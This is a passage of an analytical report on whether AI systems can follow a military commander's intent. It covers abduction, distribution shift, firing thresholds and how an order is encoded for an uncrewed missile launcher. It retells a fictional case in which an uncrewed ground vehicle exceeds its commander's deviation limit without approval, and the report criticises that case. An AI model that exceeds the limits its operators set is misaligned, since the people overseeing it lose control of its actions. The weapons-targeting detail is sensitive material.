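Both remedies also assume that the machine can detect that something is wrong. A narrow system that watches only the bridge would not stop or ask because of the floating bridge upstream, since every condition in its task still holds. To detect the problem, it would have to take into account that the bridge matters only because of the withdrawal and that a second crossing defeats the purpose. This is the best support for the premise, because even stopping or asking, the fallback for a machine that cannot interpret the intent, requires some interpretation.

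The premise may still demand too much. Shattuck's company commanders gave the expected answer about half the time at best, yet nobody concludes that they can't work from an intent. Staying within the commander's limits may be enough for a machine too.

Some of the questions Johnson considers beyond machines concern setting a purpose and have little to do with inferring anyone's wishes. He asks which national interests are worth soldiers' lives, and when a state should sue for peace instead of escalating. A machine that couldn't answer these questions might still work out that a missile team should move upstream.

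Johnson's example of battlefield medicine is more relevant. NATO's transformation command and a team at Johns Hopkins University were developing an AI assistant to help decide which casualties to treat first. Johnson asks whether the algorithm would give badly injured civilians a lower priority than soldiers after an explosion. A commander who tells medics to save as many people as possible will have a view on this but may well not have written it down. An algorithm that ranks patients by their chance of survival sets the civilians' priority without anyone having asked the commander.

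### Whether abduction needs a human

Abduction involves thinking of possible explanations and then choosing the best one. Many writers don't distinguish these two steps. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who introduced the term, was mostly concerned with how people come up with a hypothesis worth testing. Johnson uses the common modern definition, "inference to the best explanation", which emphasizes choosing.

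Computers can do the choosing by Bayes' theorem, which states how a report should change the probability of an explanation:

P(explanation | report) = P(report | explanation) × P(explanation) ÷ P(report)

An explanation becomes more probable when it makes a report more likely than rival explanations do. The table uses invented numbers to apply this to the column that turned towards the river. The first report is that trucks with long loads have halted at the bank, and the second is that their crews are putting up camouflage.

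| Explanation | Probability before the reports | Chance of long loads at the bank, if true | Probability after the first report | Chance of camouflage, if true | Probability after both reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply column | 90% | 1% | 23% | 30% | 15% |
| Feint | 5% | 20% | 26% | 10% | 6% |
| Floating bridge | 5% | 40% | 51% | 70% | 79% |

The camouflage counts against a feint because an army that stages one usually wants the enemy to see it. The calculation also assumes that, under each explanation, the first report doesn't make the second any more or less likely. The program reaches the explanation an officer would probably have chosen, even though nine in ten columns on that road carry supplies. It could have learned every number in the table by induction from past cases. Hunter and Bowen are right that induction and abduction are different, but a system can use what it learns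 by induction to carry out abduction.

Someone had to list the table's three explanations, so if the enemy is doing something else, such as laying a fuel pipeline, the program will still rank one of the three wrong explanations as most likely. The table also can't settle whether to send a missile team upstream on a 51 percent probability. That depends on how bad each mistake would be, which is the judgment that Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay assign to humans.

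Logical methods can go a little further and assemble explanations. In abductive logic programming, a programmer writes down a theory of the subject and a list of assumptions that the program may make. Given an observation, the program searches for a set of these assumptions that, together with the theory, implies the observation without contradicting anything already in the program. It may find a combination nobody wrote down, such as a feint at one place to cover a crossing at another. But each extra assumption doubles the number of possible combinations, so thirty assumptions give more than a billion. The program also can't produce an explanation that involves a pipeline if the programmer never included pipelines.

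So the difficulty is less with abductive reasoning itself than with the knowledge it needs. An officer can think of a pipeline because he knows that armies need fuel and roughly how they move it, though nobody taught him this with bridges in mind. For a small, stable subject, such as engine faults, engineers can write down nearly all the relevant causes, and a narrow system may do the whole abduction well. An enemy at a river has many more possible actions, and he has reason to choose one the engineers didn't list.

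In *Fighting with Data*, a U.S. Army War College monograph, Pfaff (2026) takes nearly the opposite view from Hunter and Bowen. He thinks AI is particularly valuable for supporting abduction, and that older targeting systems were limited almost entirely to data and induction. In his opening example, sensors find armoured vehicles in a valley, too spread out for a defence and too irregularly placed for an attack. A pattern-recognition model flags the formation as an anomaly. Soldiers suggest that it may be a feint or may be protecting something valuable, such as air defences, and they adjust the model to look for radio signals and supply vehicles that would fit either explanation. The model searches earlier reports for a precedent without anyone telling it to, and revises its assessment as evidence arrives.

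Pfaff invented this scenario, so it illustrates a division of work but does not show that it succeeds. In the example, the model detects the surprise, the soldiers think of explanations, and the model tests them. Elsewhere he also expects machines to generate candidate explanations, while people judge their meaning and the risks. This division of work may serve a headquarters very well, but it is of little use to a drone that has lost its link, because the drone cannot reach the people who would supply the missing ideas.

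He also explains why a good record may not be enough reason to trust such a system. A soldier can check a program's identification of a tank against the picture, but nobody can check a plan or an assessment of enemy intentions that way before acting on it. The outcome is also unreliable evidence of a plan's quality, because the best available plan may fail and one based on a spurious correlation may succeed. The same problem arises with Shattuck's officers who reached the expected decision by coincidence.

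### Generalising beyond the training data

Johnson quotes the physicist James Clerk Maxwell on a world "where things never happen twice". Taken literally, this would make learning useless for people as well as machines. A vehicle detector never sees the same picture twice, but it may still work well because new pictures resemble old ones in the respects that matter. The usual mathematical guarantees for machine learning assume that new cases come from the same probability distribution as the training cases. When the distribution changes, which engineers call distribution shift, those guarantees no longer apply. The system may still perform well, but its test results are no longer a reason to expect that it will.

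There is good evidence that narrow systems can fail this way. In 2020, software beat a human F-16 pilot in simulated dogfights in AlphaDogfight, a contest run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. Hunter and Bowen cite Goldfarb and Lindsay, who doubt the result because, they say, the software had become so used to complex opponents that a simpler threat fooled it. A human pilot might have found the simpler opponent easier. Hunter and Bowen also cite a February 2023 report that a person had beaten a machine at Go, years after the program AlphaGo had defeated the best human players. In war, the enemy has a strong incentive to look for such weaknesses.

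However, "machine learning is inductive" describes how engineers train a system, and the trained system need not reason in the same way. AlphaGo learned from examples which moves looked promising, but it also searched through possible continuations before choosing a move. Medical students learn from cases too, but that doesn't mean doctors can only recognise patterns. To find out whether training on examples has produced a system that can form and test explanations, one has to examine or test the system itself.

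The critics had few such tests. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), which reports an experiment with leading AI models in simulated nuclear crises, notes that earlier analytical work, including a later study by Johnson, theorised about machine reasoning without data on machines' actual decisions. Johnson wrote in 2022, and Hunter and Bowen finished their paper in the summer of 2023. Since then, researchers have built tests specifically for unfamiliar problems.

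One of them is ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. It puts a system into small, game-like environments without explaining the rules or the goal, so the system has to work out both by acting and seeing what happens. People can solve all of the environments. Leading models scored under one percent when the test came out, though that is weak evidence of what later models can do.

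A high score from a trained model is hard to reconcile with the claim that machine learning generalises only to data like its training data. A defender of the claim could reply that the developer may have trained the model on many similar puzzles, so that new ones differed only in their details. That may be true in some cases. But if environments whose rules and goals the model had to discover count as "like the training data", then much of what happens in war could count too, and the claim would rule out little.

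Puzzle environments still differ from war in ways that matter for following an intent. A puzzle's rules stay the same while the player investigates them, and no opponent changes them after noticing that the player has worked them out. The player can trust what it sees, whereas the column at the river may be there to deceive. The player can also try a move just to find out what it does, but a unit can't undo blowing up its bridge. A puzzle has its own goal, which the player can recognise on reaching it. The unit at the bridge has to work out what the commander had in mind, and nothing it sees there will confirm that it has guessed correctly. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can discover how a small world works, but it includes no commander whose wishes the system has to infer. It therefore bears much more on the claims about abduction and learning than on the whole argument.

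Such a test also bears on general-purpose models much more than on narrow ones. Hunter and Bowen use "machine learning" and "narrow AI" interchangeably, a common simplification when they wrote, but a general-purpose language model is built with machine learning and is not narrow. If such a model copes with unfamiliar environments, that counts against the claim that no trained machine can, but it gives no reason to expect more of a vehicle detector or a dogfighting program. Someone who thinks that following intent requires broad understanding could accept this result and conclude that some machines are beginning to acquire that understanding.

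### The reply that language models only look abductive

Defenders of the original argument can say that generative models remain inductive however well they perform. In *On the Stochastic Nature and Abductive Appearance of Large Language Models*, Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) argue that models which generate text by repeatedly adding the next token, a word or part of a word, rely on learned associations and do not perform abductive inference. Their answers may read like reasoning towards the best explanation, and interface design often strengthens this impression.

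The warning about appearances is sound, because a language model is trained on many explanations that people wrote after thinking a problem through. It can produce text of the same form whether or not a similar process has occurred inside it. A commander who reads a fluent account of why the enemy has halted at the river can infer little from its fluency about whether it is correct. Automation bias makes this worse. Johnson cites research indicating that people defer to machines more readily when they are under stress and short of time.

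The reply is weaker as an argument that such models cannot follow an intent. Floridi and colleagues describe the process that produces an answer, while a commander needs to know how often the answer will be right in situations nobody has rehearsed. The process matters to the commander if knowing it helps predict failures. It is also unclear how far their description fits a system that acts on its environment. In ARC-AGI-3, a model makes a move, receives the result and has to use it to choose the next move. Even if each guess comes from association, the system as a whole can discard guesses that fail, which is much of what people do when they test a hypothesis.

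A fair test would use cases in which a small detail shows that the familiar explanation is wrong. Trucks with long loads at a riverbank will suggest a floating bridge to any system trained on enough military history. If the loads are pipes and the crews have brought welding equipment but no boats, a fuel pipeline becomes the better explanation. A model that relies on association alone should get many more of these cases wrong than ordinary ones. Officers' accuracy on both kinds of case would provide a baseline. If the model's accuracy fell no further than theirs, a commander would have much less reason to care whether its reasoning counted as abduction.

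## The argument that narrow systems suffice for well-structured tasks

A commander who doubts that any machine would pass such a test can still use machines and leave the interpretation to people. The argument for this approach assumes that the commander and staff interpret the intent, that they derive from it tasks whose goal and limits they can set in advance, and that a narrow system performs those tasks. If all three premises are true, the system serves the intent without understanding it, and the army doesn't need to know whether machines are capable of abduction.

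For some weapons the conclusion is obviously true. The mines on the far approach to the bridge help the brigade withdraw, although a mine doesn't understand why. The arrangement also resembles Eben Swift's field orders. Supporters of the argument have to show that it also holds for machines that choose targets or routes.

However, a task may serve the commander's intent when the staff write it but no longer serve it an hour later, even if the system still performs it perfectly. So the argument also requires that either the task ends before this can happen or someone notices and changes the task.

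### Officials who wanted narrow systems

Senior American defence officials took roughly this position before language models became common. In April 2017, General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that narrow AI meant teaching a machine to perform a specific task. C4ISRNET reported that he described general AI as a "self-aware machine that thinks it knows what's right and what's wrong" and said the military was not interested in it. He wanted narrow AI to sift information so that people could decide faster. He also recognised that someone might misuse it by writing an algorithm that targeted every grey-haired man with a flat-top haircut, such as himself. He didn't think the United States needed to let weapons kill without human intervention.

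Bob Work, a former deputy defense secretary under Presidents Obama and Trump, went further in October 2018. Defense One's *Pentagon Doesn’t Want Real Artificial Intelligence In War, Former Official Says* quotes him as wanting narrow systems that compose and choose among courses of action for the tasks people give them. His example was a missile that finds an enemy tank formation, works out which tank is the command tank, and picks the most lethal way to attack it. He called this a "totally autonomous weapon" and approved of it. Selva and Work agreed on narrow systems but disagreed about what such systems may do by themselves. The argument is compatible with both positions because its premises concern who interprets the intent and leave open who fires.

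Neither man used "general" to mean breadth of ability. Work objected that a general system "sets its own goals and can change them", which concerns who sets the purpose. A system could have very broad abilities and still stick to the task a human gave it. Their remarks are good evidence of what the Pentagon wanted to avoid, but weak evidence that narrow systems are enough.

Work's missile also shows how much the staff have to get right beforehand. Suppose the division has started surrender talks by radio with the officer in the command tank. The missile stays within its preset parameters and kills the one person who could order his troops to stop fighting.

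### What makes a task well-structured

Staff can hand over only the tasks they can specify, so the argument depends on identifying those tasks. The usual starting point is *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973) by Herbert Simon, an American economist and pioneer of AI. Simon thought it impossible to define a well-structured problem formally, so he listed requirements and considered a problem well-structured to the extent that it meets them.

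A well-structured task needs a definite test for any proposed solution and a mechanical way to apply it. The solver must be able to represent the starting situation, the goal, the situations in between and the moves that lead from one to another. If the task involves acting on the real world, this representation must accurately predict what each action will do. All of this must take a practical amount of computation and search.

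In this report, a task is well-structured if someone can state its goal, permitted actions and test of success before it begins. A task is ill-structured if people have to work out at least one of these while doing it.

Stopping hostile vehicles at the bridge until 18:00 meets Simon's requirements fairly well. A camera and a clock can test whether the task has been done, and the system can only fire, hold fire or report. The hardest requirement to meet is predicting the effects of actions, since a burning tank might block the bridge for the brigade's own trucks. Protecting the withdrawal falls well short of almost every requirement. Nobody can list in advance all the situations that matter, and at 17:00 two competent officers might disagree about whether the operation was succeeding.

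Simon regarded the difference between well-structured and ill-structured problems as one of degree. Considering a single chess move is a well-structured problem, but playing a whole game is much less so. Architects have no definite test for a finished house design when they begin, so they break the work into smaller problems that do have tests. A military staff does much the same when it turns a mission into tasks.

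He also warned that people who solve the pieces separately may neglect how they interact, and that a later solution may undo an earlier one. For example, one narrow system might control the mines and missiles at the bridge while another plans routes for the brigade's supply trucks. If a ford downstream became jammed, the route planner would send the trucks to the bridge because it was the quickest way across. Both systems would pass their own tests, but the trucks would drive onto the mines. An engineer could connect the two systems, but would first have to foresee that they would interact.

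Simon's account makes it hard to draw up a permanent list of tasks for humans. Whether a task meets his requirements depends on both the problem and the power of whoever is solving it, so better sensors or a larger memory can make an ill-structured task well-structured. He saw no reason to think that AI would need new kinds of techniques for ill-structured problems, but the next decades were harder than this suggests. *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) recounts that by the 1980s it was clear that programs built from expert-written rules could not deal with the complexity of many real settings, and much of the funding disappeared. Recent progress came from programs that learn from examples. Simon may still have been right that well-structured and ill-structured problems differ in degree, but the difference was larger than his paper implied.

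### Prediction, judgment and the four kinds of task

Simon's list concerns the form of a problem, whereas Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, sort military tasks by what goes into a decision. The inputs include prediction, which means filling in missing information from data, such as whether a shape on a screen is a tank or where a column will be in ten minutes, and judgment, which means deciding how much each possible outcome matters. In economics, when one good becomes cheaper, people want more of whatever goes with it, as cheaper bread raises the demand for butter. Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that machine learning has made prediction less expensive and therefore judgment more valuable.

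If people can define precisely when to take each action, they can make the judgment once, in advance, and a machine can apply it to a large number of cases. Goldfarb and Lindsay compare this to medicine, where some diagnoses lead straight to a treatment, so a developer could fix the response before any patient arrives. With diabetes or depression, the right treatment depends on the patient, and a doctor has to judge each case.

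They combine the difficulty of judgment with the supply of data in a table, with one military example for each combination:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Defined judgment** | Machines have the advantage: logistics and administration | Automation is risky: targeting errors |
| **Difficult judgment** | People and machines work together: intelligence and planning | People have the advantage: strategy and command |

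Full automation looks safe only where judgment is defined and data are plentiful. The argument for narrow systems is most likely to mislead people when judgment is defined but data are sparse. The staff can specify the goal and limits perfectly, so the task looks well-structured, but the weapon may still fire on friendly troops because its training data included too few examples of them in fog. The army therefore needs both a goal and limits fixed in advance and data from conditions like those in which the system will work.

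A task can also move from one category in the table to another. Planning supply routes in peacetime belongs with logistics. Once an enemy starts to ambush convoys, last month's data on the roads are out of date, and somebody has to decide how many drivers to risk for a load of ammunition.

Goldfarb and Lindsay provide the best framework for the argument but reject its more ambitious versions. They expect full automation mostly in logistics and administration, and they think poor data and difficult judgment are the most likely conditions during military operations. *Prediction and Judgment* (2021), their later journal article, keeps the conclusion that relying on AI makes people more important in war. In the essay, they even expect junior soldiers to assess the data behind a prediction and reprogram systems when something unforeseen happens. Buying narrow systems might therefore not reduce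 an army's need for skilled people.

### The threshold for acting

The division between prediction and judgment has a simple mathematical form. Agrawal and his co-authors compare a safe action, whose payoff is always *S*, with a risky one that pays *R* in a good state of the world and *r* in a bad one. If the good state has probability μ, the risky action is better when its average payoff is higher:

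μ*R* + (1 − μ)*r* > *S*

At the bridge, the risky action is to fire on an approaching vehicle. Let *p* be the probability that firing is right because the vehicle is hostile. *B* is the benefit of firing on a hostile vehicle, and *C* is the cost of firing on one that is not hostile, each measured against holding fire. Holding fire then counts as zero, and the unit should fire when

*pB* − (1 − *p*)*C* > 0, which is the same as *p* > *C*/(*B* + *C*)

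Suppose *B* is 1 and *C* is 9, so that one wrong shot cancels out nine right ones. The threshold is then 9/10, or 90 percent, so a vehicle that is 93 percent likely to be hostile is a target, but one that is 85 percent likely is not.

A detector can supply *p*, but *B* and *C* come from the commander's purpose and may change while the camera image stays the same. The table gives invented values for four situations in which the detector reports 93 percent.

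| Situation | *B* | *C* | Threshold | Best action at 93% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original order | 1 | 9 | 0.90 | Fire |
| Ceasefire talks have begun, and a wrong shot could wreck them | 1 | 49 | 0.98 | Hold fire |
| The brigade is late, and a single tank could cut it off | 6 | 9 | 0.60 | Fire |
| The division now wants enemy vehicles to cross into an ambush | −1 | 9 | None | Hold fire |

In the last situation, hitting an enemy vehicle does harm, so no probability is high enough to justify the shot. In the third, the low threshold might permit a shot with a 40 percent chance of hitting the wrong vehicle, but the rules of engagement allow fire only on vehicles identified as hostile. A designer should treat those rules as a separate limit that no value of *B* can override.

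A narrow system with its threshold fixed at 0.9 would fire in all four situations and be wrong in two. Its detector would have worked equally well each time, so testing the detector would not reveal the problem. But a person who noticed the change could correct the system by sending it two new numbers. The argument for narrow systems is most persuasive here, because the system doesn't need any information about the ceasefire talks, provided that someone who knows about them works out what they mean for *C* and can get a message through.

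Setting the numbers beforehand is harder, because somebody has to think about the payoff in each possible situation. Agrawal and his co-authors include this effort in their model as a cost of judgment. If the staff distinguish six types of vehicle, three things a crew might be doing, four stages of the withdrawal and two levels of missile stock, they have 144 combinations. They would sensibly group many of these together, but each new factor multiplies the total.

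The threshold also works only if *p* is accurate, even when the commander has chosen *B* and *C* perfectly. Suppose the detector gives trucks the enemy has captured and repainted a 93 percent probability of being hostile, but only 70 percent of the vehicles with this score are hostile. With the original values of *B* and *C*, firing would gain 0.3 on average if 93 percent were correct, but it loses 2 on average at the true rate of 70 percent.

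The model assumes that only people can supply judgment. Agrawal and colleagues state this in a footnote, and wrote in 2018 that AI had no way to work out people's payoffs beyond rudimentary experimentation in closed environments. An engineer might now try to have a machine estimate a commander's *B* and *C* from past decisions, which would turn part of judgment into another prediction problem. Shattuck's experiment suggests that this prediction would be hard, since trained officers often got it wrong.

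### Skills, rules, knowledge and expertise

Mary Cummings, an engineer and former U.S. Navy fighter pilot, ranks tasks by the kind of reasoning they need, using three levels from the Danish researcher Jens Rasmussen and a fourth of her own. Skill-based tasks are largely automatic, like keeping an aircraft level. Rule-based tasks follow a procedure, such as a checklist for an engine fire. Knowledge-based tasks arise when no procedure fits and a person has to reason from an understanding of how things work. The fourth level, expertise, is judgment that people build through experience and use when uncertainty is greatest. Cummings expects machines to do best on skill-based tasks, if their sensors are good, and to do worse as uncertainty increases.

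Keeping a missile on a moving vehicle is a skill-based task. Checking the vehicle against the rules of engagement is rule-based. An officer guarding a bridge needs knowledge to see that a floating bridge upstream defeats the purpose. Deciding from one blurred picture whether the crossing is a feint, and how much of the company to risk on that judgment, takes expertise.

Her ranking explains a failure that a list of approved tasks can hide, which is that a task may move up the ranking while a machine is doing it. For example, checking a vehicle against the rules of engagement is rule-based until a tank advances with a white sheet hanging from its turret and its gun still pointing at the bridge. The staff may have written one rule for surrendering crews and another for advancing tanks, but this tank fits both. A system built for rule-based work would need a way to detect when the task is no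 longer rule-based. As with Holder's scale for robots, a task's place in the ranking doesn't necessarily match how hard it is to automate.

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, has made a similar argument about ethics. He thinks a battlefield robot would not need anything like a complete human morality, because armies would use it in narrow settings such as clearing a building, countering snipers or guarding a perimeter. In those settings, he argues, it needs only "bounded morality", a limited set of constraints from the law of war and the rules of engagement. He proposed a software component, the "ethical governor", to block any lethal action that violates these constraints. Arkin also compares robots with real rather than ideal soldiers, pointing out that a robot doesn't have to shoot first to save itself and has no desire to avenge dead friends.

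The British roboticist Noel Sharkey replies that even a narrow setting can require distinctions that nobody knows how to program. The law of war defines a civilian, roughly, as a person who is not a combatant, so engineers have no positive feature for a sensor to detect. The law also forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive relative to the military advantage, but there is no agreed unit for measuring either the harm or the advantage.

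Each side seems right about some settings. Sharkey's objection has little force against a ship's gun that shoots down missiles over empty sea, because the gun rarely has to tell a civilian from a soldier. The objection is much stronger at a bridge that refugees may try to cross. Bounded morality depends on someone keeping the setting within its bounds, and soldiers who send a robot into a building they believe is empty may be wrong.

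### Two verdicts on mission command

Task lists leave out the relationship between commander and subordinate, which several principles of mission command describe. In *Mission Command and Armed Robotic Systems Command and Control* (2020), the security scholar Robert Bunker judged how far each of the Army's seven principles could apply to a machine. He started from the position that mission command is "solely meant for human-to-human C2" (command and control), because machines feel neither fear nor comradeship and have no idea of honour or self-sacrifice.

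*Meaningful Human Command*, a 2026 chapter by Adam Hepworth and three colleagues in Australia, reassesses six of the seven and reaches different verdicts on four of them. (The chapter shares its main title with the 2023 paper cited earlier.)

| Principle | Bunker, 2020 | Hepworth and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | No | No |
| Shared understanding | Partly | Yes, as functional confidence |
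| Commander's intent | Partly | Yes |
| Mission orders | Partly | Yes |
| Disciplined initiative | Partly | Yes, within functional bounds |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes |
| Competence | Yes | Not reassessed |

A review by the Croatian officer Viher (2020) gives Bunker's reasons. Machines can be competent and accept risk because algorithms can handle both. They can share an understanding in the logical sense but not in the moral sense. They can partly follow an intent, carry out mission orders and show initiative when the problem is mathematically well defined, but they fall well behind people as complexity grows. Bunker ruled out trust altogether because it is an emotional bond that builds up through shared experience. His partial verdicts are close to the conclusion of the argument for narrow systems, which is that they suffice only for well-structured tasks.

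Hepworth and his co-authors reach a different conclusion mainly because they use a different standard. They accept that a machine cannot understand a mission as a person does, but they think it can have a functional model of the mission, its objectives, its constraints and the commander's intent, and that this is enough. They also think trust can be one-way, with the commander having confidence in the machine within defined limits. They support this with a fictional story and report no trial.

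In the story, enemy fire wounds a soldier and air evacuation is too dangerous, so the commander sends an uncrewed ground vehicle. The vehicle offers three routes. The commander chooses the partly hidden one, tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed, and asks it to report if a deviation will add more than five percent to the journey. When the vehicle detects that it is raising too much dust, it slows down, which adds two or three percent. Then a fallen tree blocks the track. The detour would add seven percent, and the vehicle takes it even though its message to the commander fails to get through. The commander learns of the detour partway through and approves, and the soldier reaches the surgeons.

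The functional standard is reasonable in itself, since a commander cares about what a subordinate does in a new situation. But the argument relies too heavily on the story. The vehicle's crucial decision to exceed a limit turns out well because the story was written that way. If the commander had set the five percent limit because friendly artillery was about to shell the next valley, the same reasoning would have led to the same decision and killed the patient. To tell the two cases apart, the vehicle would need to know the reason for the limit, which a functional model might or might not contain.

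Nobody can yet check whether it does. According to the chapter, what machines understand is "neither measured, formalised, nor even defined" in research on shared understanding. The change from a partial yes to a full yes therefore seems premature for shared understanding and intent. The two verdicts hardly conflict on mission orders within a well-defined task.

The chapter also gives less support to narrow systems than its table suggests. Hepworth and his co-authors write that a robot with only a few actions in very constrained contexts "will offer little utility for a commander", though the troops may find it useful. They therefore require more breadth from a system, even though they require less understanding. Kate Devitt's 2023 paper fits the argument for narrow systems better. It proposes advance control directives, in which commanders would decide beforehand which well-bounded actions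 a system may take in a range of scenarios. These are modelled on the documents in which patients set out the care they would want if they could no longer speak for themselves. Patients do not always fall ill in the way they planned for, and a military staff would have the same difficulty with situations its directives did not anticipate.

### When the enemy changes the task

The main objection to the argument is that an enemy can turn a structured task into an unstructured one. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect this, writing that if AI becomes good at solving a given problem, "a savvy adversary will attempt to change the problem". Jon Lindsay's *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* broadens the point to explain why commercial success is a poor guide to war. Businesses use AI where the law is stable, data are available and similar cases recur. War tends to destroy those conditions, and the enemy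 has good reason to help destroy them. Lindsay accepts that a drone swarm might quickly beat a company of soldiers who fight as soldiers do today, but he doubts that the company would still be fighting that way.

An enemy can interfere with *p*, *C* and *B* in the threshold formula. He can make *p* unreliable by painting his trucks in the brigade's colours, or raise *C* by driving refugees onto the bridge among his vehicles. He can also build a floating bridge upstream, which reduces *B* to almost nothing because stopping a vehicle at the old bridge no longer protects anybody. Better machine learning might help identify the painted trucks, but it wouldn't help with the floating bridge, since the system would still be identifying vehicles correctly.

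Supporters can answer that armies may add structure as well as lose it. Lindsay himself expects forces that adopt AI to introduce more institutionalised procedures to make it work. At the bridge, the brigade could close the road to civilians, fit its own vehicles with coded transponders and have the weapons switch themselves off at 18:00. These measures would help, but each has a drawback. Refugees may not hear about the closure, the enemy may capture a transponder, and a fixed switch-off time would leave the battalion still on the far bank at 18:00 without protection.

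The objection is much weaker for a missile in its last thirty seconds of flight than for a system that guards the bridge all afternoon. If the enemy changes the situation, the staff can give the guarding system a new task, but they have to know about the change first, and they can't rely on the system to report it.

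## How an intent is turned into instructions a machine can execute

Before the staff can give a machine a task, or replace one that no longer makes sense, somebody has to write the task in a form the machine can execute. This step, called encoding, turns an intent into goals, limits and stop conditions. The case for narrow systems depends on encoding because the machine has to work without whatever the encoder leaves out.

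### Encoding the bridge order

Suppose the unit at the bridge has an uncrewed missile launcher on the near bank, with a camera and a program that detects vehicles. At 11:00 an operations officer and an engineer begin encoding the order for it.

They start with the objective, which the launcher must be able to measure. They define "closed" as zero hostile vehicles passing a line at the far end of the bridge. The line is at the far end because a wreck halfway across would block the brigade as well as the enemy.

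The target class is harder to define. "Enemy" describes whose side a vehicle is on, but a detector recognises shapes and can only choose among the categories in its training data, such as tank, armoured carrier, truck and car. The officer and the engineer choose the models of tank and carrier that the enemy uses, excluding any vehicle that answers the brigade's transponder signal. They leave out trucks because most trucks on the road are civilian. An enemy supply truck can therefore drive across unhindered, which contradicts the objective.

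The area is the last 1,500 metres of road on the far side, and the time window is noon to 18:00. A machine can easily keep to these limits with a map and a clock.

The prohibited effects come next. The launcher must not damage the bridge or hit civilians near a target, even if doing so would help achieve the objective. A human gunner would hardly need to be told this, but the engineer has to turn each prohibition into a calculation. To protect civilians, the launcher may not fire if the detector finds a civilian vehicle within 100 metres of the point of impact.

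The launcher may fire only if the probability that the target is hostile is at least the confidence threshold. This threshold was set at 0.9, based on the benefit of a correct shot and the harm of a wrong one.

Finally, they decide when the launcher should stop and when it should refer a decision to an operator. It stops at 18:00, on command, or if the camera fails, and it refers any vehicle with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9. If nobody answers, it holds fire. A vehicle moving at 40 kilometres per hour covers 1,500 metres in 135 seconds, so it gets through if the operator takes longer than that to answer.

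The launcher now repeats one test several times a second. It fires if

*type* ∈ *T*, *position* ∈ *A*, 12:00 ≤ *t* < 18:00, *p* ≥ 0.9, and the program predicts no prohibited effect,

where *T* is the list of target types, *A* is the area, *t* is the time and *p* is the probability that the vehicle is hostile. The objective is missing from this test. The launcher could use it to report how well it is doing, but no decision to fire depends on it. The withdrawal does not appear anywhere.

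| Field | Encoded as | What the encoding loses |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | No hostile vehicle passes the far end of the bridge | The reason for closing the bridge |
| Target class | Enemy models of tank and carrier that give no friendly transponder signal | Captured trucks, enemy supply trucks, the chance that a friendly transponder is broken |
| Area | The last 1,500 metres of the far road | A floating bridge upstream |
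| Time window | Noon to 18:00 | A battalion still on the far bank at 18:00, or a withdrawal that finishes early |
| Prohibited effects | No damage to the bridge, no shot within 100 metres of a civilian vehicle | A crew that is trying to surrender, civilians on foot |
| Confidence threshold | 0.9 | Ceasefire talks, or any other news that changes the cost of a mistake |
| Stop or ask | Stop at 18:00, on command or if the camera fails; ask between 0.6 and 0.9 | Anything strange to which the detector gives a high probability |

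The encoders could recover some of these losses by writing down what the order assumes. *Meaningful human command* (Hepworth et al.) notes that an intent statement often includes assumptions along with constraints and resources. At the bridge, the order assumes that the enemy has no other crossing within a few kilometres and that the last friendly unit will be over by 18:00. If a reconnaissance drone then reported a second crossing, the software could alert an officer. But this only works if the encoders realised they were making the assumption and some sensor or report can show that it has failed.

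### Formal languages for orders

Engineers have worked on this problem for decades, at first so that simulators could carry out real orders. In a 1999 presentation, *Deep Understanding of Courses of Action*, the computer scientist Paul Cohen noted that command and control assumes shared understanding. The well-trained people who normally receive orders are very good at understanding, but he thought computers were not. One early proposal kept the standard five-paragraph military order but gave its free text a fixed structure.

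Ulrich Schade and Michael Hieb went further and wrote a formal grammar for orders. Each task fills the same set of slots, including who gives it, who carries it out, where, when and why. It also has a label, so that other tasks can refer to it. In this style, the bridge task would look roughly like this:

*block; brigade; A Company; enemy vehicles; at the bridge; start 12:00; end 18:00; in order to enable withdrawal-1; label block-1*

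The "why" slot preserves part of the purpose by pointing to another task. If the division cancels withdrawal-1, a program that follows the pointer can warn that the reason for block-1 no longer applies. If nobody has reported withdrawal-1 complete by 18:00, it can prompt a decision on whether to keep the bridge closed. However, it would miss the floating bridge, because both tasks would still be under way and the pointer between them would be intact. The slot records that closing the bridge enables the withdrawal, but not how, so the program cannot detect that a second crossing stops this from working. Hieb and Schade later proposed slots for the intent statement itself, covering the purpose, key tasks and end state. The order can then include the missing information, but a program still needs a way to use it.

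C2SIM, a standard published by the Simulation Interoperability Standards Organization in 2020, builds on this kind of work. It provides a common format for exchanging orders, reports and starting situations among headquarters software, simulators and robots. Borgers, Spaans and colleagues had earlier applied a language for orders to simulations with software agents in *Using a Command and Control Language to Simulate Operations*. NATO research groups have tried C2SIM and its predecessors in multinational experiments, largely to see whether one country's simulator could execute an order sent from another country's headquarters software. A successful trial shows that the order arrived intact, but doesn't test what the receiving system does when the order no longer fits the situation.

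With these languages, a person or another program has to fill the slots. *How a machine can understand the command intent* (Schadd, Sternheim and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool intended to let commanders write their intent freely. The tool finds the relevant information in the text and shows the commander a visual summary, like the back brief a human subordinate gives. It then produces a measure of effectiveness, a number for how well a plan achieves the intent. A planning program could run many courses of action through a simulator and use this measure to compare the results.

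The researchers proposed a quantitative metric for how well the tool interpreted an intent, and tried the results on platoon commanders of the 11th Airmobile Brigade. The commanders were pleasantly surprised by how well it interpreted intents and liked being able to check its interpretation. This is encouraging evidence about how the tool interprets an intent, but weak evidence about the measure of effectiveness. In the bridge example, the summary might correctly show both the closed bridge and the withdrawal while the measure counted only the enemy vehicles that the unit stopped. A commander who approved the summary would not notice what the measure left out. Schadd and colleagues describe the measure as a first step.

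In *Meaningful human command*, Kate Devitt proposes advance control directives that would contain nine kinds of content, including the machine's capabilities and vulnerabilities, the terrain and weather it may work in, the missions it may perform, and who is responsible for which functions. One of the nine covers the commander's goals, risk preferences and values, which a firing rule leaves out.

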